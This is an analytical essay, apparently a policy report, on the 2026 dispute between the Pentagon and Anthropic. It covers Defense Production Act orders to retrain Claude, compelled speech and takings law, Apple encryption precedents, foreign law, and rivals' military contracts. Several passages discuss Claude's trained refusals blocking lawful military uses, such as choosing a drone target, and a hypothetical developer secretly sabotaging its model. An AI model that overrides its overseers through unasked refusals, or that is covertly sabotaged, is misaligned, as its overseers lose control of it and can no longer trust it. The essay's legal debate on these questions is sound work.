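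An order of this kind would have less practical effect than one would expect from the legal argument, because it would only cancel a promise that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Any refusals trained into the model would remain. If the Pentagon put Claude in charge of a swarm of armed drones, Claude could still refuse to choose a target, even though the Pentagon would have the legal right to use it for the strike.

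### Retraining the model

The Pentagon would then need the harshest order, which would require Anthropic to retrain the model to stop refusing. Engineers would have to write or collect examples of the model complying, train it on them, test the result and deliver a replacement.

Rozenshtein thinks a retrained model looks much more like a new product, and it isn't clear that the Act can require a company to make something it does not already sell. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have claimed it can. Baker disagrees, arguing that if Congress had wanted this, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". The wording of the priority power partly supports him, because the president may compel acceptance only "for the purpose of assuring such priority", and a company can hardly give one customer priority for a product that nobody else can buy.

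The government has textual arguments too. The Act covers anyone "capable" of performing the contract, and Anthropic is plainly capable of retraining Claude. The Act also defines services to include the development of a critical technology item. The government could add that Anthropic already does custom work, since it tailored Claude Gov to national security customers. A machine shop that makes parts to its customers' drawings can't refuse a rated order just because it has never made that particular part. This may be the government's best argument, although Anthropic chose to do that custom work and never offered to train a model for the two uses it restricts.

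Courts might also apply the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency claiming a power of vast economic or political significance to point to clear authority from Congress. The doctrine featured in the Supreme Court's decision this year against President Trump's emergency tariffs. The government would answer that the Act exists to let a president direct private companies. That answer is persuasive for ordinary priority orders but less so for a demand to redesign a product against its maker's judgement.

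Because disobeying such an order is a crime, Bullock expected Anthropic to comply under protest and ask a court to suspend it within days. Hegseth might not have needed to win that case. Baker has observed that officials can sometimes use such a power as leverage just by having it available. A company deciding whether to sign a contract has to consider what would happen if it misjudged an untested statute.

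Congress has so far not resolved these ambiguities. On 4 March the House Financial Services Committee voted 25–16 against an amendment by Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley. The amendment would have stopped agencies from blacklisting companies that refuse to deploy high-risk technology where it could harm US citizens, according to Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026). In April the same committee unanimously approved a bill that would confine the priority power to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. That would be a modest limit, since the president can declare a national emergency himself.

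The Act also needs regular renewal. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the Act's expiry from 30 September to 11 December. The extension was part of a stopgap funding measure that became law in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026).

### Can a company be both essential and a threat?

In its August order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California pointed out that Hegseth's threats were inconsistent. He threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have required him to treat Anthropic as essential to national security, but days later he labelled the company a danger to national security. Judge Lin took this as one sign that officials didn't fear sabotage. Rozenshtein had pointed out the same inconsistency before Hegseth issued the label.

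The best reply is that depending on a supplier can itself be dangerous. A hospital that relies on a single manufacturer for an anaesthetic, and worries that the manufacturer will stop selling it, would want to secure its supply now and find another source as soon as it could. On this view, both of Hegseth's threats addressed the same risk, that a supplier might withhold something the military needed. The six-month phase-out fits this explanation, since the Pentagon evidently could not stop using Claude at once. Hegseth also presented the order and the label as alternatives. Even a Lawfare article arguing that the label was unlawful conceded that Claude poses "some concerning vendor reliability issues" from the government's perspective.

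This reply works if the government feared that Anthropic would refuse to help, but not if it feared that the company would secretly damage its own model, which Michael also put forward. It would make no sense for an official who believed that to order the company to build a new version for use in war, because the order would give Anthropic a grievance and an opportunity to sabotage it. The government's position is therefore easier to defend under Section 4713, as the D.C. Circuit interprets it, than under Section 3252, which requires an adversary.

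### The San Bernardino iPhone

American courts have come closest to addressing forced retraining in a dispute over a phone. In December 2015, a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone that the county had issued to the husband, and the county consented to a search. But nobody had the passcode, and the phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses.

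On 16 February 2016, magistrate judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock an iPhone. Apple had to supply software that would disable the phone's erase function, remove the delays between passcode guesses and let the FBI enter guesses electronically, so that a computer could try every combination. Pym limited the software to that one phone and allowed Apple to keep it on its own premises. The FBI needed Apple's help because an iPhone would run such software only if it carried Apple's digital signature.

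Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, opposed the order in a public letter to customers, and the company asked Pym to withdraw it. Pym had relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue the orders they need to carry out their other decisions. In 1977 the Supreme Court used that law to make a telephone company help the FBI install a device that recorded dialled numbers. Apple replied that the telephone company already used such devices in its business, whereas the FBI wanted Apple to create something it had deliberately never made. Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks.

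Apple then raised constitutional objections. It argued that computer code is speech, and that the order would force it to write code expressing a view of privacy that it rejected. It also argued that forcing a company so remotely connected to the crime to do this work violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process. The government answered that the code was a tool with no public audience, and that Apple's general objection to the investigation did not make the software a message.

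Pym never ruled on these arguments. The day before the hearing in March, the government asked her to postpone it because an outside party had shown the FBI another way into the phone. A week later the FBI had the data, and the government asked her to cancel the order. In February, another magistrate judge, James Orenstein in Brooklyn, had refused a similar request in a separate case, holding that the government wanted the court to give it "authority that Congress chose not to confer". The government appealed to a district judge but dropped the case after someone gave investigators the passcode, so neither dispute reached an appeals court.

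Rozenshtein describes the courts as sceptical of the FBI, although Pym had granted an order and Orenstein had refused one. He rightly adds that the government would have a stronger starting position under the Defense Production Act, which expressly gives the president a power to compel. Apple's argument that Congress had never authorised the order would therefore be weaker for Anthropic, but Apple's distinction between using an existing product and creating a new one would apply almost unchanged.

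### Would forced retraining compel speech?

The First Amendment bars the government from making people express views they reject. In *West Virginia v. Barnette* (1943), the Supreme Court applied this rule to protect schoolchildren who refused to salute the flag. An order that only cancelled a usage policy would not make Anthropic express a view, and neither would an any-lawful-use clause. An order to retrain Claude is a closer case because it would require people at Anthropic to write something.

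Lower courts have partly accepted that code is speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed but upheld a ban on posting a program that decrypted DVDs, reasoning that the ban targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed. The Pentagon would make the same argument about a targeting model, which it wants for what the model does.

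Anthropic's best precedent might be *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not require a web designer to create wedding websites for same-sex couples. The Court treated her custom designs as her own speech even though customers paid for them. Anthropic could argue that it also produces custom written work, and that it writes down the values it trains Claude to hold. Rozenshtein writes that if those training decisions are editorial choices, forced retraining would make the company express values it rejects.

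But the web designer's work was for public display. Few people would read a classified model's output, and those who did would know that the Pentagon had ordered the change. A developer's choices also may not remain speech once a model turns them into behaviour. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some choices about what to show in a social media feed are protected expression. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, asked in a separate opinion whether this would hold if a platform left the choices to an AI system.

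The content of the order would probably matter a lot. If the Pentagon ordered Anthropic to train a model that locates a vehicle in a satellite image, even when the location will guide a weapon, the order would be close to the DVD program. An order to train a model that tells analysts mass surveillance is morally acceptable would look much more like the flag salute. Most of what the Pentagon wanted from Claude seems closer to the first example.

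Even if a court found that the order compelled speech, the government could still defend it by showing a compelling need and no less restrictive way of meeting it. National security would readily qualify as a compelling need. Showing that there was no less restrictive way would be harder, because Hegseth had said that the Pentagon had other vendors, and an agency that can buy an unrestricted model elsewhere doesn't need to force one developer to make one.

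### Would it take the company's property?

The Fifth Amendment also forbids the government from taking private property for public use without fair payment. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property for this purpose, and a developer's unpublished model weights would probably qualify. But a takings claim is of limited use to a developer that wants to keep the safeguard, because the usual remedy is money. A rated order is also a purchase, so the government would already be paying the developer.

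The property argument is stronger against seizure. During the San Bernardino case, government lawyers noted that if Apple preferred not to write the software, it could hand over its source code and signing key so that the FBI could do the work. An AI developer would similarly surrender its model's weights and let the Pentagon's engineers train the refusals out. That would weaken the developer's speech claim, since it would not have to write anything it disagreed with, but it would have to give up its most valuable asset.

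The Defense Production Act once let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. A president who took the weights without new legislation would also have to overcome the precedent of *Youngstown v. Sawyer* (1952). President Truman had seized the country's steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court held 6–3 that he had no authority to do so. The government would probably try to present any demand for the weights as an allocation of materials, on which there is almost no case law.

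### Britain's secret notice to Apple

Nine years after San Bernardino, Apple faced a broader demand in Britain. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Office can serve a company with a technical capability notice. The notice requires the company to maintain the means to carry out surveillance warrants, and can require it to remove encryption it has applied. Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* states that these notices are secret and that recipients may not disclose them.

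Apple received such a notice in January 2025, according to TechSpot, and the news leaked a few weeks later. The notice concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts most of a customer's iCloud storage so that Apple cannot read it. It would have given the Home Office access to iCloud customers' data worldwide, according to a court filing reported in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*.

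In February 2025 Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain and told existing users they would have to turn it off. Computer Weekly reported Apple's statement that it had never built a "backdoor or master key" and never would. Apple could keep that promise because British customers went back to ordinary iCloud storage. Apple holds the keys to most of the data stored there, so it can answer a warrant for it. British users lost the safeguard even though Apple refused to build what the Home Office wanted. The withdrawal did not satisfy the demand for data from users in other countries.

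Apple challenged the notice in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about British surveillance. The Home Office tried to keep the whole case secret, but the tribunal refused. Meanwhile, the United States objected to the notice. An agreement between the two countries bars each from targeting the other's citizens' data. Britain withdrew the demand in August 2025 under American pressure, according to JURIST's *UK withdraws Apple data access mandate amidst pressure from US*. Figueiredo (2026), in *End of Apple’s UK encryption dispute sheds little light on future privacy*, reports that the tribunal dismissed Apple's case that October on a technicality, without ruling on the power itself.

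Apple has since filed a second complaint, against a new notice that covers only users in Britain, according to Channel Insider's *Apple Challenges New UK Demand for Access to Encrypted iCloud Data* (2026). On 4 August Liberty (2026), a civil liberties group that joined the first challenge, said the tribunal had scheduled a September hearing on how to manage the claims. The narrower notice removes the strongest American objection, so Apple may get less help from the US government this time.

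The British power would be of limited use against the safeguards Anthropic defended. It exists to help officials obtain communications and data, so the Home Office might be able to demand access to people's encrypted conversations with an AI model, but it probably could not demand that the model stop refusing to plan an attack. An AI developer under a British notice may also be able to withdraw the affected feature, as Apple did, while a company under a valid rated order has to deliver.

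### European and Chinese law

For most of the market, the European Union's AI Act instead requires safeguards. Since August 2025, it has placed safety duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations belongs to this group. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, reduce the serious risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. The European Commission can fine a developer that breaks these rules up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

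The same law excludes AI systems that a developer supplies or a government uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The AI Act therefore would not prevent a European defence ministry from demanding a version with no restrictions, or require the developer to supply one. National law would determine whether the ministry could compel the developer to agree.

The exclusion covers AI "systems", meaning finished products, while the safety duties for the most capable developers apply to the underlying "models". If a developer sold a separate military model only to armed forces, the exclusion would almost certainly protect it. If the developer instead weakened a single model that it also offered to the European public, its safety duties would still apply, even if another government had insisted on the change. A developer under an American order to retrain its model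 would therefore have good reason to create a separate version for the military.

Chinese law imposes the broadest duty to assist the state. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for that help, and the law makes no exception for a company's usage policy. People who obstruct the agencies' work can be detained.

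Lawyers disagree about how far Article 7 reaches. The duty applies "in accordance with law", and Article 8 requires intelligence agencies to respect the rights of individuals and organisations, so a company could in theory argue that a demand went too far, though it would be unlikely to succeed against a security agency in a Chinese court. The law doesn't define assistance, so an agency could ask a developer for a model that does what the public version refuses to do. Beijing does require some safeguards in services offered to the public, where its 2023 rules on generative AI oblige providers to prevent content that endangers national security or undermines state power.

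### Which powers have governments used on AI models?

The clearest American example is a reporting requirement, which is much milder than an order to remove a safeguard. President Biden's October 2023 order used the information-gathering part of the Defense Production Act to make AI developers report on their training, safety tests and model weights. Several Republicans criticised the order as overreach, and Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Rozenshtein thinks this use of the Act would make it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all. But it is weak support for forced retraining, because it required developers to describe their models, not to change them.

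Trump has used the Act for other purposes since threatening Anthropic. In June he invoked it for voluntary agreements among munitions companies (CBS News, *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*), and in October his administration turned to it to increase fuel production (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*, 2026). There is no public record of an American order compelling a developer to drop a use restriction or retrain a model.

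The European safety duties apply to AI models, but they require safeguards rather than their removal. The known British notices concern cloud storage, and no public case shows a Chinese agency using the intelligence law to change how a model behaves. In both countries, the recipient of an order would have to keep it secret, so the lack of a public example is poor evidence that no such order has been issued. An American developer could probably challenge a Defense Production Act order in open court, as Anthropic did with the security labels.

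## Does the label push other developers to weaken their safeguards?

Anthropic kept the two restrictions that Hegseth wanted removed, even after the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk. Critics of the label worry more about its effect on other developers. They expect a chilling effect, in which fear of official punishment deters lawful speech or conduct, even among people the government has not punished.

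Critics argue that a label costs a developer far more than the contract in dispute, so other developers try to avoid one by dropping limits that the Pentagon dislikes or by no longer defending them in public. The change then spreads beyond military work, they argue, because a company's military and commercial models share much of their training and staff. Any of these steps could be wrong. A rival might leave government work instead, which would not affect its safeguards, or it might sign the Pentagon's terms to win the business Anthropic lost rather than to avoid a label. To prove a chilling effect, critics would have to show that rivals gave up more than they would have if the Pentagon had only cancelled Anthropic's contract.

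### What refusing costs

Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year. The company told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the government's measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Suppose another developer expects a lasting label to cost it $2 billion in a year. If there is a 5 percent chance that the government applies a label and the courts leave it in place, the expected loss is $100 million, about as much as the contract was worth in a year.

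A developer that refuses the Pentagon's terms loses the contract with or without a label. A 5 percent chance of a label doubles the expected cost of refusing, from $100 million to $200 million. Suppose the developer values its restriction at $150 million a year because its employees and customers care about it. It would keep the restriction if it risked only the contract, but would drop it if it thought the chance of a lasting label was above 2.5 percent.

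The break-even probability changes a lot with the assumed amounts:

| Yearly cost of a lasting label | Break-even if the contract is worth $100 million a year | Break-even if it is worth $40 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 20% | 8% |
| $2 billion | 5% | 2% |
| $5 billion | 2% | 0.8% |

These figures assume that the developer cares only about its average loss, that a label does no harm if a court soon suspends it, and that signing eliminates the risk of being labeled. A developer that fears ruin would give in at a lower probability. One that thought the Pentagon might label it anyway would have less reason to sign.

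The smaller contract value may be more realistic, since $200 million was a ceiling. Anthropic reported in its share-sale prospectus that government agency contracts account for less than 1 percent of its annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. One percent of its 2025 revenue would be about $46 million, although the prospectus figure may leave out sales through contractors such as Palantir.

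The $2 billion estimate is harder to defend. It covered the label, Trump's ban at every agency and Hegseth's boycott, but Lin suspended the ban and the boycott within a month. The Section 4713 label that remains in force applies only to Pentagon work. Anthropic also made the estimate while asking a court for relief. In the prospectus, where overstating a loss could put off investors, it wrote only that it "may experience material revenue losses". But it has not abandoned the larger claim. *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian news report in Adevărul that draws on Al Jazeera and Reuters, reports the company's claim that the exclusion cost it billions in missed business, a figure no court has tested.

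Anthropic's sales meanwhile grew rapidly. Its revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. The filings imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter, and Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* gives $11.56 billion for the second and $16.96 billion for the third. The number of customers who had spent at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months rose from about 950 to 11,900 in a year. On 19 November, with the label still in force, the company raised $81.3 billion in its stock market debut.

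This growth doesn't show that the label was harmless. A loss of $2 billion would be about 6 percent of the nine-month revenue, too little to detect in figures that were growing so quickly. The weaker parts of the accounts can't be blamed on the label either. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported slower growth and a return to an operating loss, but the company was also spending far more on computing. In a separate government action with its own commercial cost, the Commerce Department had imposed export restrictions in June on two of Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company disabled for all customers until the department relented.

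Anthropic's growth shows that a developer can refuse the Pentagon, receive a label and still prosper, but this would reassure only rivals in a similar position. Anthropic had rapidly growing demand from private companies and very little direct government revenue. A smaller developer that sells mainly to defence contractors could lose most of its business if it received the same label, so it would have much more reason to give way.

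### How the cost reached other companies

According to Lin, more than one hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the government's measures, expressing "deep fear, confusion, and doubt", and investors raised similar concerns. Before she suspended the measures on 26 March, defence contractors had begun reviewing their use of Claude, and many were looking to end it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration. That is not a defence agency, so the partner was probably reacting to Trump's government-wide ban, which Lin later held unlawful.

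Four technology trade associations described the effect on contractors in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the D.C. Circuit in April. They reported "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray", but gave no numbers and named no companies. Much of their complaint was that Claude is hard to remove, because a contractor may have used it to write code years earlier and may be unable to tell which lines came from it. For some members, replacing Claude would take at least six months of development.

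The Pentagon made this harder by allowing almost no exemptions. Its chief information officer can grant a temporary exemption in "rare and extraordinary circumstances", and only if the applicant submits a plan to manage the risk and shows it has no workable alternative. The Pentagon gave its own components 180 days to remove Claude but, according to TechNet, pressed contractors to start complying within days or weeks.

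A contractor choosing an AI model for a targeting display or a maintenance database now has to consider whether the model's developer might fall out with the Pentagon. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, reports Anthropic's warning that customers may delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra contractual protections. Companies list risks liberally in a prospectus, so the warning is not evidence that many customers have done so. But pressure to weaken safeguards could plausibly spread this way without any official threatening another developer, because customers would want developers to avoid disputes with the government and developers would want to keep their customers.

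The associations predicted instead that technology companies will "rationally recalculate" whether government work is worth the risk if an agency can turn a contract dispute into a security finding. A company that stops selling to the government loses those sales but keeps its safeguards. The military might still end up with fewer safeguards, even if no company weakened its own, because the developers that cared most about their limits would leave and the Pentagon would buy from the rest.

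The associations' brief gives no example of a member dropping a safeguard out of fear, although one would have helped their case for overturning the label. The omission is only modest evidence that no member had done so by April, because a member might well have been reluctant to admit it, even anonymously.

The Pentagon has since made the danger look broader. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael telling CNBC on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's stock market debut, that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. He blamed its terms of service, which he said ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. This seems to conflict with the court record, in which Anthropic held out for only the two restrictions. But a rival that believed Michael would conclude that restrictions much more ordinary than Anthropic's could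 lead to a label.

### What rivals accepted in their contracts

Developers were loosening their limits on military use before the label. OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its public usage policy in January 2024. In February 2025, Google dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. By July 2025, the Pentagon had given both companies and xAI agreements with the same $200 million ceiling as Anthropic's. Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum made the any-lawful-use clause standard for all of them, and Axios reported in February 2026 that xAI had accepted this standard for classified work.

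OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work on 27 February, the same day that Trump and Hegseth announced their measures against Anthropic. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) includes part of the contract, which lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". Anthropic had refused essentially the same term. OpenAI said it had still kept three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. It also claimed that the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's.

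| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws"; this includes tracking them with purchased personal data |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | The model may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
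| Technical limits | A trained model, but Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses it or block any use | A trained model that runs only in the cloud, behind filters that OpenAI operates and updates |
| Developer's staff | No role in operations | OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances |

OpenAI's weapons term is much weaker than Anthropic's. Its contract refers to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve each strike. If the Pentagon approved a swarm of drones that choose their own targets, Anthropic's restriction would forbid using Claude to direct them. OpenAI's term would forbid using its models this way only if a law or policy required human control of that swarm, and the Pentagon writes much of the policy.

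OpenAI relies on its technical arrangements to fill this gap. It argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which a cloud-only contract rules out. This is less of an obstacle for a drone that stays connected than for one that loses its radio link, since a model in a distant data centre could choose a target and send the coordinates. OpenAI would then depend on its filters and staff to notice such use. It says it can run and update those filters at its own discretion, and that it did not supply a model without safety training.

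The surveillance term became stronger after the label was announced. The first version barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but tied this to existing legal authorities. On 2 March OpenAI published an addition that covers deliberate tracking with "commercially acquired" personal information. Suppose an agency buys Americans' web-browsing records from a data broker and asks the model to list everyone who read about a protest. The government could have argued that the original wording allowed this, because buying the records may be legal. The addition fairly clearly prohibits it, although a government lawyer could still use the phrase "consistent with applicable laws" to argue otherwise. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement.

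One gap in OpenAI's wording is that it covers only "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance. Amodei had warned the Pentagon of a similar problem, that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

OpenAI also claimed that its limits would still apply if the law changed, because the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". The published text only partly supports this claim. It cites the weapons directive by its date, 25 January 2023, but mostly refers to surveillance laws by name, and courts often read such references as including later amendments. Unpublished parts of the contract may resolve this.

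Amodei dismissed OpenAI's arrangement in his leaked memorandum, calling its safety layer "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor hours after the Pentagon had cut off his company, and part of his criticism is mistaken. OpenAI pointed out that other developers had removed technical guardrails for national security customers and relied on usage policies, which fairly describes Claude Gov, where monitoring was thin. OpenAI would have some chance of noticing if an analyst broke the rules, while Anthropic would have had almost none. But OpenAI's promise, unlike Anthropic's, mostly does not cover conduct that the law might allow.

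The evidence on Google is an April report by The Information, a technology news site, that the company had signed a classified agreement allowing its AI to be used for any lawful government purpose. The agreement reportedly included language against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no veto over lawful operations. Google also reportedly agreed to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. If that is accurate, Google made concessions on its software as well as its contract terms, at least for the government's version of its model.

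These contracts show that rivals accepted weaker use restrictions than Anthropic's, but not that the label caused this. xAI agreed before the label existed, and OpenAI can hardly have negotiated a classified contract in the few hours after Hegseth's post, though it may have known of his threat for several days. Google signed later, after seeing the consequences of refusing, so fear could have played a larger part in its decision. But Google had already dropped its weapons pledge, and the Pentagon was demanding the same clause from everyone.

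Rivals also had a commercial reason to sign, since Anthropic's exclusion left a large customer looking for suppliers. That opportunity would have existed even if the Pentagon had only cancelled Anthropic's contract. The January policy and the prospect of new business are enough to explain most of the contracts' terms.

OpenAI kept more technical control over the Pentagon's use of its models than Anthropic ever had, and the Pentagon still signed a deal with it. A developer watching both cases might accept the government's wording and enforce its own limits through filters, cloud access and staff. That would change the type of safeguard without necessarily weakening it. This approach may be harder to repeat now, because Trump's June memorandum tells agencies to make sure that no company can prevent them from using an AI system their missions depend on.

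### Have developers gone quiet?

There is little evidence either way on whether the government's measures deterred anyone from speaking, which is a separate question from the legal test.

Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies, including OpenAI and Google, gave the most direct warning in a brief supporting Anthropic in California. They argued that the measures threatened to "chill open deliberation" about AI among the people who understand it best. The California court cited their brief to support its finding that the measures would deter speech. Their prediction is worth taking seriously because they know how their colleagues discuss safety and what their employers tolerate. But it is still a prediction, and they made it while publicly opposing the government and working for companies that sell to it.

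Some companies also spoke out. OpenAI said when it announced its own contract that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk, and that it had told the government so. It said it had also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to all developers and to try to resolve the dispute with Anthropic. OpenAI was gaining from its rival's exclusion, so it had little commercial reason to object. The four trade associations opposed the label in court, although member companies can use an association's brief to criticise a customer without using their own names.

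Anthropic also kept warning about the risks of AI. In the autumn Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down, and the company's prospectus warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic already had the label by then, so it had less to lose by speaking out than a developer without one.

Others may still have chosen to stay silent. An executive who decides not to publish an essay leaves no public record, and only people who were not deterred sign briefs. Caution might also appear as a change of tone. OpenAI presented its limits as ones the Pentagon already shared, and wrote that officials had made clear they considered mass domestic surveillance illegal. That may have been an accurate account of friendly talks, or a careful way to keep a limit without appearing to challenge the customer. Internal emails or interviews with staff could show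 which it was. The public record shows that several people and companies kept speaking, with no clear case of one that stopped.

### Do the changes reach other safeguards?

The D.C. Circuit counted trained refusals as manipulation, so a developer that wanted to reduce its exposure might train its model to refuse less, whatever its contract allowed. This incentive is limited because every major developer trains its models to refuse something. To fall outside the court's definition, a developer would have to remove even the refusals that almost everyone wants, such as refusing to help make a nerve agent. It could still reduce refusals in disputed areas such as surveillance.

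There is no public evidence that any developer has weakened its safeguards because of the label. OpenAI said in February that it was unwilling to remove key technical safeguards to improve performance on national security work, but that was before the ruling. Google's reported promise to adjust its filters concerns software around the model, not the model's training. Outsiders could check public models for a change by giving successive versions the same sensitive requests and counting the refusals. A drop in refusals would not prove that the Pentagon was responsible, since developers also remove refusals that annoy ordinary customers. Nobody outside the government and its suppliers can run this test on classified models, where a change would most likely appear first.

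Contractors may pass on the pressure more effectively than developers do. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that government contractors that depend on Anthropic's models risk breaching their contracts and losing service. A contractor that prefers to use one model for all its work, including work for private customers, may choose a supplier with fewer disputes. That could reward developers with looser limits, but it would not necessarily make the models less safe. For example, a hospital that buys the contractor's scheduling software would get a different model, but that model's commercial safeguards might be as good as Claude's.

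The clearest weakening of a general safety commitment in this period came from Anthropic itself. Its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the protections the company should have as its models become more capable. Earlier versions committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company's stated reason was that stopping while less careful developers carried on could make the world more dangerous.

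The Pentagon probably did not cause Anthropic to change its scaling policy, despite the suspicious timing. Anthropic could not have rewritten the policy in response to an ultimatum it received the same day. The Pentagon had been pressing the company since the autumn, and Hegseth wanted new models quickly, so a faster Anthropic might have pleased him. But he was demanding that Anthropic drop its use restrictions, which the scaling policy did not govern, and two days later Amodei publicly refused. If Anthropic had been trying to appease the Pentagon, it would more likely have conceded that demand.

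Anthropic gave up a promise to pause because it did not expect its rivals to pause with it, which shows that competition alone can weaken a safeguard. This complicates the chilling-effect argument because a developer that relaxed a commercial safeguard after the label could give the same explanation, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether fear of the government had contributed.

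## Who should decide how the military uses AI it has bought?

Once a developer drops a use restriction, for whatever reason, the Pentagon alone decides how to use the model within the law, and many people think it should. The two courts ruled on what the government may do to a supplier that resists, but neither had to decide whether a supplier should have a say.

Despite their rhetoric, the two sides agree on some points. Amodei accepts that the Pentagon makes military decisions. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, accepts that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business". They disagree about whether a company that sells to the military may withhold some lawful uses.

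### Elected officials answer for the use of force

A president who orders a reckless strike may lose the next election. Congress can cut off funding and question the secretary of defence under oath, and officers who break the laws of war can face a court martial. Voters have no comparable power over Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. When a company's terms forbid something the law allows, the company limits a choice that voters gave to people they can remove. O’Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, wrote for the America First Policy Institute that operational control "can't rest with a private permission structure".

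This argument doesn't depend on whether Anthropic's limits are wise. People who like them might feel differently about a chief executive who refused to let his software help defend an ally he disliked. Anthropic's own warnings about AI arguably make the argument stronger, because leaving a private company to decide how a state may use a technology seems odder the more dangerous the technology is. In November a Trump-aligned think tank cited those warnings when it urged the full D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case, as Foretek (2026) reported.

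Anthropic's supporters reply that a company that won't let its product be used for something has not decided whether the government may do it. A group of former senior national security officials, including the former State Department legal adviser John Bellinger, told the D.C. Circuit in Society for the Rule of Law's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic PBC vs. Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic may "configure its products as it sees fit for lawful uses", just as the Pentagon may refuse to buy them. The Pentagon can use another model or train its own, and its officials answer to voters for that choice. Anthropic's restrictions would amount to a veto only if the Pentagon had no alternative, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many.

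The reply is weaker when the military already depends on the product. O'Neill argues that when a company has become "materially intertwined" with military operations, the government has good reason to treat its conditions as a supply chain concern. A commander in the middle of a war can't easily change suppliers. In this case, though, both restrictions were in place before the Pentagon came to rely on Claude, and it was the Pentagon that asked for new terms.

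A supplier's reasons for wanting a limit also matter. In an email of 15 January, Amodei told Michael that Anthropic's proposals came from its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". An aircraft maker relies on the same kind of knowledge when it sets a maximum speed, and few people would call that limit a veto over air operations. Anthropic also had moral reasons, and it has no more expertise in morality than anyone else. The accountability argument is much stronger against the moral reasons, at least for weapons. It is less convincing for surveillance, because the restriction protected Americans from their own government, and voters can't punish surveillance they don't know about.

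Secrecy weakens accountability for weapons too. In April, without announcing it, the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how the military picks targets. The only edition the public can read dates from 2018, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a June Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. Members of Congress may know more, but they can't easily debate it with their constituents.

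The Center for Constitutional Rights, a human rights group, argued in connection with the litigation that neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon "gets to define for themselves" what counts as safe or lawful AI targeting. It also warned that Anthropic's officers could face prosecution if the military used Claude in war crimes. Such a prosecution would be unlikely in an American court, but the possibility gives a supplier its own reason to care how the military uses its product after the sale.

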